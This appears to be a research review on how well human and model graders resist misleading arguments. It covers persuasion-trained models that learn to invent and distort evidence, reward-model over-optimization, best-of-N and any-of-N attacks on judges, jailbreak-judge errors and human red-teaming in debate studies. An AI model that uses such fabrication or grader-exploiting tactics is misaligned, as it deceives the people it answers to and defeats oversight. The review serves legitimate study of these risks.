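*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model learns when it is trained only to convince. The study used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. One model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and had three turns to convince a second model, the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief that it should convict.

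The juror was sceptical, with a starting belief of 10%. After 100 steps of training, the prosecutor with 4 billion parameters raised that belief to 96% on average, compared with 59% before training. The prosecutor with 8 billion parameters also reached 96%, compared with 47% before. The number of evidence claims the prosecutors invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. They also distorted real evidence more often and put more direct pressure on the juror to change its belief. This behaviour carried over to settings outside the training, where the same models had to sell a house viewing or give nutrition advice.

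Honest tactics worked too. Wei and colleagues compared the tactics used in 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the strength of each case and the setup. Distortion, pressure and invention were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger changes in belief, but logical argument was also associated with larger changes. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so the model could end up using whichever tactic was easiest to learn.

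The researchers also asked one version of the model whether various claims were true, and it was better at spotting inventions from late in training than from early on. The arguments had become more convincing to the juror but less plausible to a model checking them against the evidence. A person with the case file might have rejected many of them, but the study used no human graders. The prosecutor did not always argue for something false, so the change in the juror's belief doesn't measure how often the juror was fooled.

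Rules about evidence probably influence which tactics survive training. Radhakrishnan, like Khan and colleagues, had a program verify quotations and instructed the judge model to trust only the verified ones. When Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, the model seemed to get better at finding the strongest evidence for its side. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but selective quotations can still fool a grader who can't be fooled by invented ones, so training is likely to shift the model from inventing quotations to choosing them selectively.

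An attacker can also learn without changing its weights. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved the instructions given to a debater. They began with 35 sets of instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each generation, debaters using these instructions competed before a judge model, and a language model wrote variations on the better half of each family. Like trained weights, the surviving instructions can be used on new questions.

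In an example run, the rationality family led for most of the 20 generations, and deception overtook it only in the last two. A researcher who had stopped at generation 17 would have concluded that reasoned argument was the most persuasive approach. This was only one run, so the late change might not recur. The run also used debate, where an opponent can expose a lie. In another run, the instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts. A lone adviser faces no opponent, so deception might take the lead sooner.

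### What can hide a stronger attack

A trained attacker gives a better estimate of the worst case only if the training works, and failed training can make an unreliable grader look reliable. No attacker beat the larger verifiers in 8,000 steps, which shows that those verifiers were hard to exploit with that much training, but an attacker trained for 80,000 steps might have succeeded. Kirchner and colleagues similarly note that they had no simple way to check a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family. Testing an attacker before training isn't enough either, because training can make it more persuasive. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

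The choice of reward also affects how persuasive a model becomes. One of Kirchner and colleagues' rewards gave a sneaky prover a fixed penalty whenever it wrote a correct solution. The prover quickly learned to be wrong, but became convincing more slowly. Another reward gave the same penalty to every solution with a below-average score, right or wrong, which put convincingness first. A prover trained with this second reward could still exploit the smaller verifiers in rounds where the first prover had stopped succeeding, so a researcher who tried only the first reward would have overestimated the verifiers' accuracy. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a persuader rewarded during the conversation based on the listener's belief became much more effective than one rewarded only for the final outcome, and its advantage carried over to listener models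 it hadn't trained with.

A judge model that is too easily convinced causes a different problem. If it gives a weak argument nearly the highest possible score, the attacker can gain little by finding a better one. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), language models playing the listener changed their beliefs even in response to trivial arguments, while a listener built on an explicit probability model resisted them. The ranking of persuaders also depended on which simulated listener they faced. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between language models' judgements of persuasion and its effect on people, so an attacker may train for a long time on a score that poorly reflects how well its arguments persuade people.

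Finally, the attacker may refuse to argue for a falsehood, or may argue for it less persuasively than it could. Radhakrishnan checked for refusals before starting expensive training. The Old Bailey experiment gives some idea of how much persuasive power an attacker loses when it avoids dishonest tactics. When Wei and colleagues penalized these tactics, their number fell by more than half, but the change in the juror's belief grew by only 26% to 27% over 200 steps. Without the penalty, and with a slightly different prompt, it had grown by 76% for the smaller prosecutor and 132% for the larger one in 100 steps. Training a model to be honest may limit its persuasiveness in the same way, in which case its arguments don't test the grader against the strongest ones.

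Refusals can also distort the fooling rate directly. Suppose an attacker concedes on 40% of its assigned questions and fools the grader on half of the rest. The fooling rate is 30% across all questions, but 50% across those where it argued for the wrong answer. The second figure is closer to the rate for an attacker that never concedes, although it may be too high if the attacker concedes mostly on the answers that are hardest to defend.

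## Whether arguments chosen by a judge model also fool people

Researchers use a judge model to select arguments mainly because human verdicts take so much time and so many people. Suppose a study has 50 questions with 16 candidate arguments each, and ten people judge every argument to estimate how often it convinces. That takes 8,000 verdicts, or 400 hours at three minutes each. Judging one argument for an answer also affects how a person judges the next, so each question needs 160 different people. A judge model can score all 800 arguments without those hours of human work, and it can score each one independently of the others.

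The search finds the argument that best convinces the judge model, which may not be the one that best convinces people. Transfer is the degree to which arguments that convince the judge model also convince the real grader. Transfer can be poor even between two language models. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the best-of-8 advocate lost nearly all of its advantage when a different model judged.

### How much of the gain carries over

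Take all the arguments that an attacker might write for one wrong answer. Let J be the judge model's score for an argument and H its persuasiveness to people, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If J and H are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

$$H = \rho J + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the part of human persuasiveness that has nothing to do with the judge model's score. Best-of-N keeps the argument with the highest J. On average, that J equals $m_N$, the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The selection ignores ε, which therefore still averages zero, so

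$$\mathbb{E}[H_{\text{kept}}] = \rho\, m_N.$$

The search gains a fraction ρ of what it would gain if the judge model ranked arguments exactly as people do.

Turning this into a fooling rate requires a scale for persuasiveness. The probit scale converts a probability into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −0.84. Suppose unselected arguments fool people 20% of the time on average, and their persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale. Their mean persuasiveness is then −0.94, slightly below −0.84, because strong arguments raise the average rate more than weak ones lower it.

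With ρ = 0.5 and 16 draws, the kept argument's average position is −0.94 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.77 = −0.50. An argument at that position would fool people 31% of the time, and the average rate across the arguments the search might keep is 32%. With ρ = 1, the average position rises to −0.06 and the fooling rate to 48%.

| Draws (N) | Expected maximum | Fooling rate, ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
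| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 48% | 32% | 26% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62% | 39% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 75% | 45% | 32% |

A search with ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 draws does worse than one with ρ = 1 and 16 draws, so improving the judge model can help more than drawing sixty times as many samples. With ρ = 0.5, matching the 48% would take about 2,700 draws, because the expected maximum grows very slowly with N, while the gain is proportional to ρ.

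The search only compares arguments for the same question, so the judge model needs to agree with people about which arguments for the same wrong answer are more persuasive. If a researcher pools arguments from many questions, the model and people may agree largely because both accept more wrong answers on hard questions than on easy ones. Their judgments could therefore have a correlation of 0.7 in the pooled data even if the correlation within each question is close to zero.

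### When more search finds the judge model's flaws

In the normal model, more draws never make the result worse as long as ρ is positive. Real judge models can behave differently. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a search pushes an imperfect score very high. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. Then they ran best-of-n with the imitators and had the gold model score the winners.

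The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger imitators had smaller values of β, so their gold scores held up better under heavy search.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the judge's score is the true value X plus independent normal noise Z, each extra point of score brings an expected gain in true value of

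$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)},$$

which equals ρ² and is never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that differ from those the reward model had seen in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, a reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The distribution of the judge's errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and considers only the outputs that score above some threshold. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error. As the threshold rises,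 the average true value of the outputs above it falls back to the average for all outputs, so selecting for high scores eventually gains nothing. If the error has very thin tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps growing as the threshold rises.

A small example shows how this could mislead a study of graders. Using the table's numbers, suppose that the judge model ranks arguments exactly as people do, except that one argument in 200 contains a quirk that earns it the top score but makes no difference to people. With 16 draws, the search rarely includes an argument with the quirk, and the fooling rate is 46%. With 100 draws, the rate is 45%, instead of the 62% in the table. With 1,000 draws, the search almost always returns an argument with the quirk, and the rate drops to 20%, the same as with no search. A researcher who ran only the largest search would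 conclude that people resist selected arguments well. Checking the judge model against people on 100 ordinary arguments first would miss the quirk 61% of the time. Converting the scores to probabilities wouldn't help either, since best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

It is uncertain how common such errors are. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. That suggests light-tailed errors, although they measured the scores rather than the errors. Their theorems about thresholds also require errors to be independent of true value, which they doubt is the case in practice.

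Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to Gao and colleagues' design with newer models and asked how far the useful amount of search depends on the data behind the judge. In their theoretical model, a judge that has learned from M pairwise comparisons can't raise the true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence that the search spends and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra draws increase K but not M. Once K exceeds the second term, more search can't raise the limit, and it may start to exploit the judge's errors.

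Aouad and colleagues trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 draws and recorded the highest gain that each judge reached. For the smallest judge, a curve based on the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain and one based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line in M explained only 57%. Returns diminish quickly under either curve, and increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only 40%.

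Both experiments used a reward model in place of people, so they show how one model's choices transfer to another. People may have weaknesses that no reward model shares. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Evidence from people and newer judge models

The most direct test would show people the argument that a judge model ranked highest for a wrong answer and a random argument for the same answer, then compare how often each one fools them. The next three studies each test part of the process, but none makes this comparison. Khan and colleagues' experiments with people didn't isolate the effect of selection either.

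*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is about attacks that try to make chatbots produce harmful text. Researchers in that field usually let a judge model decide whether an attack has succeeded. The study ran five kinds of attack on four chatbots, using 100 harmful requests, and collected human ratings for 6,642 outputs. A judge model had already flagged every one of these outputs as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but this doesn't fit its own totals, or its observation that higher harm ratings were rarer.)

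As the attacks optimized further, the share of outputs that people considered harmful stayed largely flat. One attack, which sampled up to 10,000 outputs per request, had the highest success rate in one comparison according to the judge model, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. Sampling many outputs gives a judge many chances to make a mistake, and a search that stops at the first apparent success will often stop at one.

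The flat human ratings are weaker evidence of poor transfer than they look, because the judge models' scores didn't rise consistently during the attacks either, so there may have been little improvement to transfer. The "coin flip" in the title describes judge models' accuracy on outputs that another judge had already flagged, in a sample balanced between harmful and harmless. That filter had removed the obvious refusals, which are the easy cases. The figure is therefore weak evidence of judges' accuracy on ordinary outputs, but it is relevant to a search, which also passes on only what a judge model has approved. People in this study supplied the correct labels for harmfulness, and nobody was trying to convince them of a wrong answer.

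The second study has wrong answers and arguments for them, but no human graders. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They changed only the explanation beside the answer. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with a plain explanation, 28.6% with a step-by-step rationale and 29.9% with an explanation that used persuasion techniques. Each type of explanation therefore raised the fooling rate from about 58% to 70% or 71%.

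The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, and their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Mostly, they had become more willing to accept any answer that came with an explanation, without getting clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. An argument can therefore make one judge model more likely to accept a wrong answer and another less likely.

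Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, from citing experts to making threats, and found that the judge models agreed poorly on which worked best. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, was 0.14 for one version of the explanations and 0.16 for the other. This suggests that a technique's success on one judge model is a poor predictor of its success on another. However, much of the disagreement could be noise, because the techniques differed little in their average effect and the typical judge's own ranking of them correlated only 0.24 between the two versions. Individual arguments might also transfer between judges better than techniques do.

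In the same study, three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had no correlation with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. A researcher who asks a judge model "how persuasive does this sound?" may therefore select for rhetoric that has no effect on verdicts. It is probably safer to have the judge model grade the answer and use its confidence in the wrong answer as the score, as Khan and colleagues did.

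Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, showed people messages that a model had selected. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to persuade them of a given position. They rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. As a judge, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. In some conditions, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

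| Persuading models | Candidates per turn | Extra opinion change from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 405 billion parameters | 12 | +2.32 points |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 12 | −0.08 points (not significant) |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 20 | +0.80 points |

Selection made the Llama models more persuasive. It raised the effect of the smaller one from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. It worked better than training the models to imitate successful conversations, which produced no significant gain. Selection also made the Llama models less accurate, as the share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.22 points.

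The gains for the commercial models may have been small because the judge was poor at predicting which of their replies would persuade people, or because the replies differed little in persuasiveness. In the derivation above, the gain is the product of ρ, the spread in persuasiveness and the expected maximum, so a narrow spread limits the gain as much as a poor judge does. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, which would fit the second explanation. The increase from 12 to 20 candidates probably mattered less, because it raises the expected maximum only from 1.63 to 1.87. All candidates at a given turn also followed the same persuasion strategy, and the researchers think that choosing across strategies could have worked better.

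These results measure changes in opinion rather than grading accuracy. Participants reported what they thought about political positions, most of which have no answer key, so a gain of 2.32 points on an agreement scale can't be converted into a fooling rate. The experiment shows that a model's choice of messages can transfer to people. It is still unknown how much it would transfer to a careful grader who has a source text and a reason to be suspicious.

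### Improving the match with people

One remedy is to average the scores of several judge models, in the hope that their individual errors cancel. If each of k judges has correlation ρ with people, and any two judges have correlation r with each other, the correlation between their average and people is

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

If four judges each have ρ = 0.5 and share only what also persuades people, then r = 0.25 and the correlation rises to 0.76. In the earlier example, the fooling rate with 16 draws would rise from 32% to 40%. If the judges instead share most of their mistakes and r = 0.8, the correlation rises only to 0.54 and the fooling rate to 34%.

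The evidence from harmful outputs is closer to the second case. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings, and on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right only 17% of the time when all the others were wrong. But Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining reward models reduced over-optimization. How the scores are combined probably matters. An argument can get a high average because a single judge gave it an enormous score, but if arguments are ranked by their lowest score, they have to convince every judge to rank highly. That would filter out arguments that exploit one model's quirks, but not those that exploit quirks the models share.

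Researchers can also train the judge on human verdicts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with opinion change. For a study of graders, the training data should be people's decisions to accept or reject wrong answers. Ratings of general quality could teach the judge to prefer sound arguments, when the search needs it to pick out persuasive wrong ones. Collecting enough data may be a problem. Gao and colleagues' reward models hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found suggests that each further improvement will take far more data than the last. Noise in the verdicts may be less of a problem. When Aouad and colleagues added enough randomness to change a third of the labels, the gains still followed the same kind of curve, though less tightly.

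If the judge is trained only once, on ordinary arguments, a stronger search will still find arguments unlike its training data. The usual remedy is to collect new verdicts on those arguments, retrain the judge and search again. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds of this kind adds β d ln k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round. In this estimate, retraining reduces the damage from over-optimization but doesn't recover what the search loses to ordinary noise.

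The most promising remedy may be to let people choose among the judge model's top few arguments. Suppose that the judge model in the earlier example, with ρ = 0.5, scores 100 arguments. The one it scores highest would fool people 39% of the time. If the researcher took the top five and knew which of them people find most convincing, the rate would be about 53%. Choosing by ten human verdicts on each of the five is less reliable but still gives roughly 47%, nearly as high as a perfect judge model would reach with 16 draws. This takes 50 verdicts per question, while testing all 100 arguments in the same way would take 1,000. Luck will inflate the winner's rate among those ten people, so the reported figure has to come from new graders.

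The same human check can detect over-optimization if it compares arguments from searches of different sizes. A researcher might show people the argument the judge model scored highest out of 16, out of 100 and out of 1,000, along with one drawn at random. If the top argument out of 1,000 fools fewer people than the top argument out of 100, the larger search has probably started to select arguments that exploit the judge model's errors, and the smaller search gives the better estimate of how badly people can be misled.

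## Using people to write the misleading arguments

A judge model imperfectly predicts what convinces people, so some researchers have people write the misleading arguments. In this human red-teaming, they recruit writers, give them wrong answers to defend, and measure how often graders accept those answers. The difficulty of the test depends on who the writers are, what they know about the question and the graders, how much they earn for fooling a grader, whether they see the graders' reactions, and how many attempts they get.

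### Attempts and feedback as a search budget

A writer can apply best-of-N herself by drafting several arguments for a wrong answer and submitting the most persuasive one, if she can tell which that is. In the earlier example, choosing the best of four arguments raised the fooling rate from 20% to 34%, but only if the selection matched people's reactions exactly. A writer whose drafts vary by the same amount could instead show each of her four drafts to five people and keep the one that convinces the most people. The fooling rate would then be roughly 28%, and each question would require 20 verdicts.

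Feedback also helps the writer with arguments she hasn't written yet. In a conversation, she can respond to a grader's doubts as they come up. She can also learn what tends to work from the verdicts on earlier questions, much as a model does in training, and apply it to every later question. A person's search budget therefore includes the attempts per question, the feedback on each attempt and the hours of practice. Even if two studies both use expert writers, the amount of searching those writers do may be very different.

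### Skilled debaters with one attempt

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal reasoning. The same people served as consultants and judges, so a consultant often knew from experience what a judge would look for.

In each round, the consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, including 500 characters of verified quotation. The judge then replied with questions and a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. Human consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the consultant had about three chances to adapt to the judge's reactions. The consultant couldn't start again with a new judge.

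Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Only about half of the human consultancies were dishonest, so sampling error alone gives the 40% figure a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 54%. GPT-4 quoted 169 characters of new text per round, compared with 402 for people, and 26% of what it quoted was repetition. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 was honest (74%) than when it was lying, perhaps because it lied badly and judges noticed.

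The judges also varied in skill. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this variation, and its estimates imply that a typical judge was right in about 75% of human consultancies, a judge one standard deviation below typical in about 60%, and a judge one standard deviation above in about 86%. With GPT-4 as consultant, the same range was 52% to 97%, possibly because some judges had learned how to make it reveal the right answer. These figures combine honest and dishonest consultancies, and they are rough because there were only 96 human consultancies, or about five per participant.

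The consultants may not have been trying to maximize the fooling rate. Participants competed on a leaderboard that scored debaters by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, and the same rule presumably applied to consultants. A consultant who leaves every judge at 45% fools none of them and scores −1.15. One who brings half of the judges to 90% and leaves the other half at 10% fools half of them but averages −1.74. A worst-case test needs writers who are willing to take risks, which this rule discourages.

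The consultants also had limited practice. The researchers held regular feedback sessions in which participants discussed what had gone wrong, but they introduced consultancy only in June 2023 and stopped collecting data in August. During that time, consultants worked out how to handle requests for contrary evidence, and judges learned to choose for themselves which parts of the story to ask about. The 40% figure therefore depends on how quickly each side improved.

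Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. Their point is about debate, but it applies equally to consultancy. They add that reading the transcripts can't easily show whether such strategies exist, because the reader would have to invent a better strategy and then guess whether the judge would have fallen for it.

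### How close writers came to the best argument

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried to judge how much better the arguments could have been. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they hired 14 freelance writers, chosen from 112 applicants partly through a paid trial. The writers read QuALITY passages and argued for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three supporting quotations. They earned $18 per passage, plus 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents for a right one. Unlike the leaderboard, this bonus directly rewarded a high fooling rate. However, the writers had to work out from the passage which answers were wrong, because the researchers didn't tell them until afterwards.

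Between rounds, writers could see how many of five judges had chosen each answer they defended. They could apply what they learned to new questions but couldn't rewrite an argument that had failed. The researchers estimated that writers spent about an hour on each passage. With around 14 questions per passage, that is roughly four minutes per argument, including the time to read a story of about 5,000 words. The writers were experienced and had a good incentive, but their search on any one question was very short.

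In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues hired other freelancers to rebut these arguments. Four of the researchers then read four randomly chosen passages and rated every argument from 1 (poor) to 10 (the best possible), with two raters per passage. Arguments for wrong answers averaged 7.2 and those for right answers 7.5. Rebuttals averaged 7.1 when they supported the wrong answer and 7.9 when they supported the right one. For five questions per passage, the raters also noted whether a much more convincing argument was possible, but the paper doesn't report how often they thought one was.

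The score of 7.2 suggests that the writers could have done better, but it doesn't mean they achieved 72% of the highest possible fooling rate. Raters based their scores on whether they could think of a more convincing or more appropriate argument, so an argument could get a 10 because nobody thought of a better one. Raters might also have been wrong about what would convince a judge. A researcher could measure how much the shortfall matters by asking the raters to write the better arguments they had in mind and testing both versions on new judges.

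The wrong answer was also easier to defend on some questions than on others. The writer defending it was at a clear disadvantage when the question asked about a plain fact in the story. But if the question asked for an interpretation, such as the story's mood, both answers could be partly right, so accepting the official wrong answer may reflect a reasonable reading rather than a mistake.

Neither study measured how often a misleading argument succeeds on its own, because judges who saw arguments always saw one for each answer. In the follow-up, judges could also read the passage for up to five minutes. They chose the wrong answer 20.4% of the time with the first round of arguments and 17.1% without them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, judges chose the wrong answer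 13.3% of the time with the arguments and 13.7% without them.

### Searching for a strategy over many debates

The writers in these studies looked for a good argument on each question. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a longer search for dishonest strategies that work on many questions. Researchers and contractors debated physics problems in front of human judges. Some participants helped design the rules, so they knew where the rules might be weak. When a dishonest debater found a winning tactic, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. For example, after dishonest debaters evaded questions, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims that the opponent could challenge. When debaters exploited ambiguous wording, the researchers introduced a form of cross-examination to expose inconsistencies.

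This process led to a problem that Barnes and Christiano couldn't solve, which they call obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is long and contains a few flawed steps, but neither debater knows which steps are flawed. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't show the judge where the reasoning fails.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that tests show isn't prime, although nobody has found its factors. Suppose a debater claims it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, but they believe a dishonest debater could construct less obvious ones for every physics question they had been studying.

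Spot checks don't help much against such an argument. If one step of a 100-step argument is flawed, a grader who checks ten steps at random misses the flaw 90% of the time. A sound argument would also pass the check, so passing is only weak evidence that an argument is sound. A grader facing a lone adviser is worse off than the judges in these debates, who had an opponent warning them that something was wrong.

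A writer with four minutes and one attempt would be unlikely to invent this strategy. It emerged after people had tried simpler tactics, seen the rules change and tried again. Barnes and Christiano report no fooling rate, and they say the strategy's value is less clear in ordinary free-text debate, where a dishonest debater already has many other tactics. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. Their questions were about stories, and debaters could settle many points with a quotation.

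### People compared with newer models

GPT-4's poor performance as a dishonest consultant in 2023 is no longer a good guide to how models compare with people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with people recruited online as persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. During the quiz they chatted with a persuader, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were assigned to argue for.

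When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a person argued for it. When Claude argued for the right answer, they chose it 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a person. Balanced accuracy was therefore only 3.4 points lower with Claude, even though the fooling rate, the share who chose the wrong answer when it was argued for, was 10.3 points higher. Both fooling rates include quiz takers who would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Claude's influence declined over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' did not, so a short test might overstate how well the model would do against a grader who deals with it every day.

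The human persuaders in that study weren't experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against people with much more skill and preparation. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

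| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 points |

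The models beat every group by 4.1 to 8.2 points. In a separate experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the model by 21.3 pence.

The coaching is a rare test of whether feedback makes people more persuasive. In two four-hour sessions, debaters could practise against the model, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the model would have written instead. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their estimated effect on opinions grew by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). Choosing better persuaders seems to have mattered more. The tournament's top performers moved opinions 2.5 points further than random workers, although they also had more practice and better pay.

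Like the earlier experiments on political opinions, these are only indirect evidence about expert grading, because participants had no correct answer to find and no reward for spotting a false claim. Still, how much people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false, which is worrying for graders. A grader with the relevant documents and a reason to check them might do much better.

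The models' lead over people may also be smaller in a typical grading test. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Tests of graders often limit argument length and let writers prepare in advance, which removes much of the benefit of speed. Under those conditions, expert debaters may still be about as persuasive per argument as a model, but the model can produce far more arguments to choose from.

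### Teams of people and models

A model could draft many arguments, and a person who knows the graders could choose or edit one. No published study appears to have measured how often such a team fools a grader. Liu and colleagues banned AI tools, and Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations. The coached debaters had studied the model's suggestions, but they had to write every message themselves.

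How much a person's choice adds depends on how well they can predict what graders will accept. In the earlier example with 16 drafts, a person whose choices had a correlation of 0.7 with persuasiveness would achieve a fooling rate of about 38%, compared with 32% for a judge model with a correlation of 0.5. But skilled persuaders may not predict this well. In 71% of the human conversations in the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

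A person's edits could make an argument more persuasive by removing a claim that a grader would recognize as false, or less persuasive by cutting the detail that made it convincing. To separate the effect of editing from the effect of choosing a draft, a researcher could start with one set of drafts and test three arguments on different graders: the judge model's choice, the person's choice, and the person's choice after editing.

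## How the drop grows with search budget and attacker strength

An attacker with N arguments for a wrong answer can use them in two ways. In an any-of-N attack, it shows them to the grader one after another and succeeds if the grader accepts any of them. In a best-of-N attack, a judge model picks one argument and the grader sees only that one. The fooling rate changes with N very differently in the two attacks.

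In the earlier example, unselected arguments fool people 20% of the time. If each argument gets an independent verdict, an any-of-N attack succeeds 59% of the time with four arguments and 97% with 16. Best-of-N succeeds only 34% and 48% of the time, respectively, even with a judge model that ranks arguments exactly as people do.

Any-of-N rises faster because it benefits from luck as well as quality. An argument that convinces only one reader in five will probably convince somebody if the attacker keeps trying, but best-of-N gets only one verdict. Any-of-N also doesn't need a judge model, so it loses nothing when a judge model would disagree with the grader. The two curves coincide if the grader always gives the same verdict on the same argument and the judge model predicts that verdict perfectly. An attacker with a private copy of a language-model grader is roughly in this situation.

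The any-of-N curve applies when a model can resubmit rejected work, or when several reviewers see different versions and one approval is enough. The best-of-N curve applies when an attacker has only one attempt but a good idea of what persuades the grader, such as a model that trained against a reward model and now has to convince a human reviewer. Accuracy drops faster on the any-of-N curve, and an organisation can move towards the best-of-N curve by limiting resubmissions.

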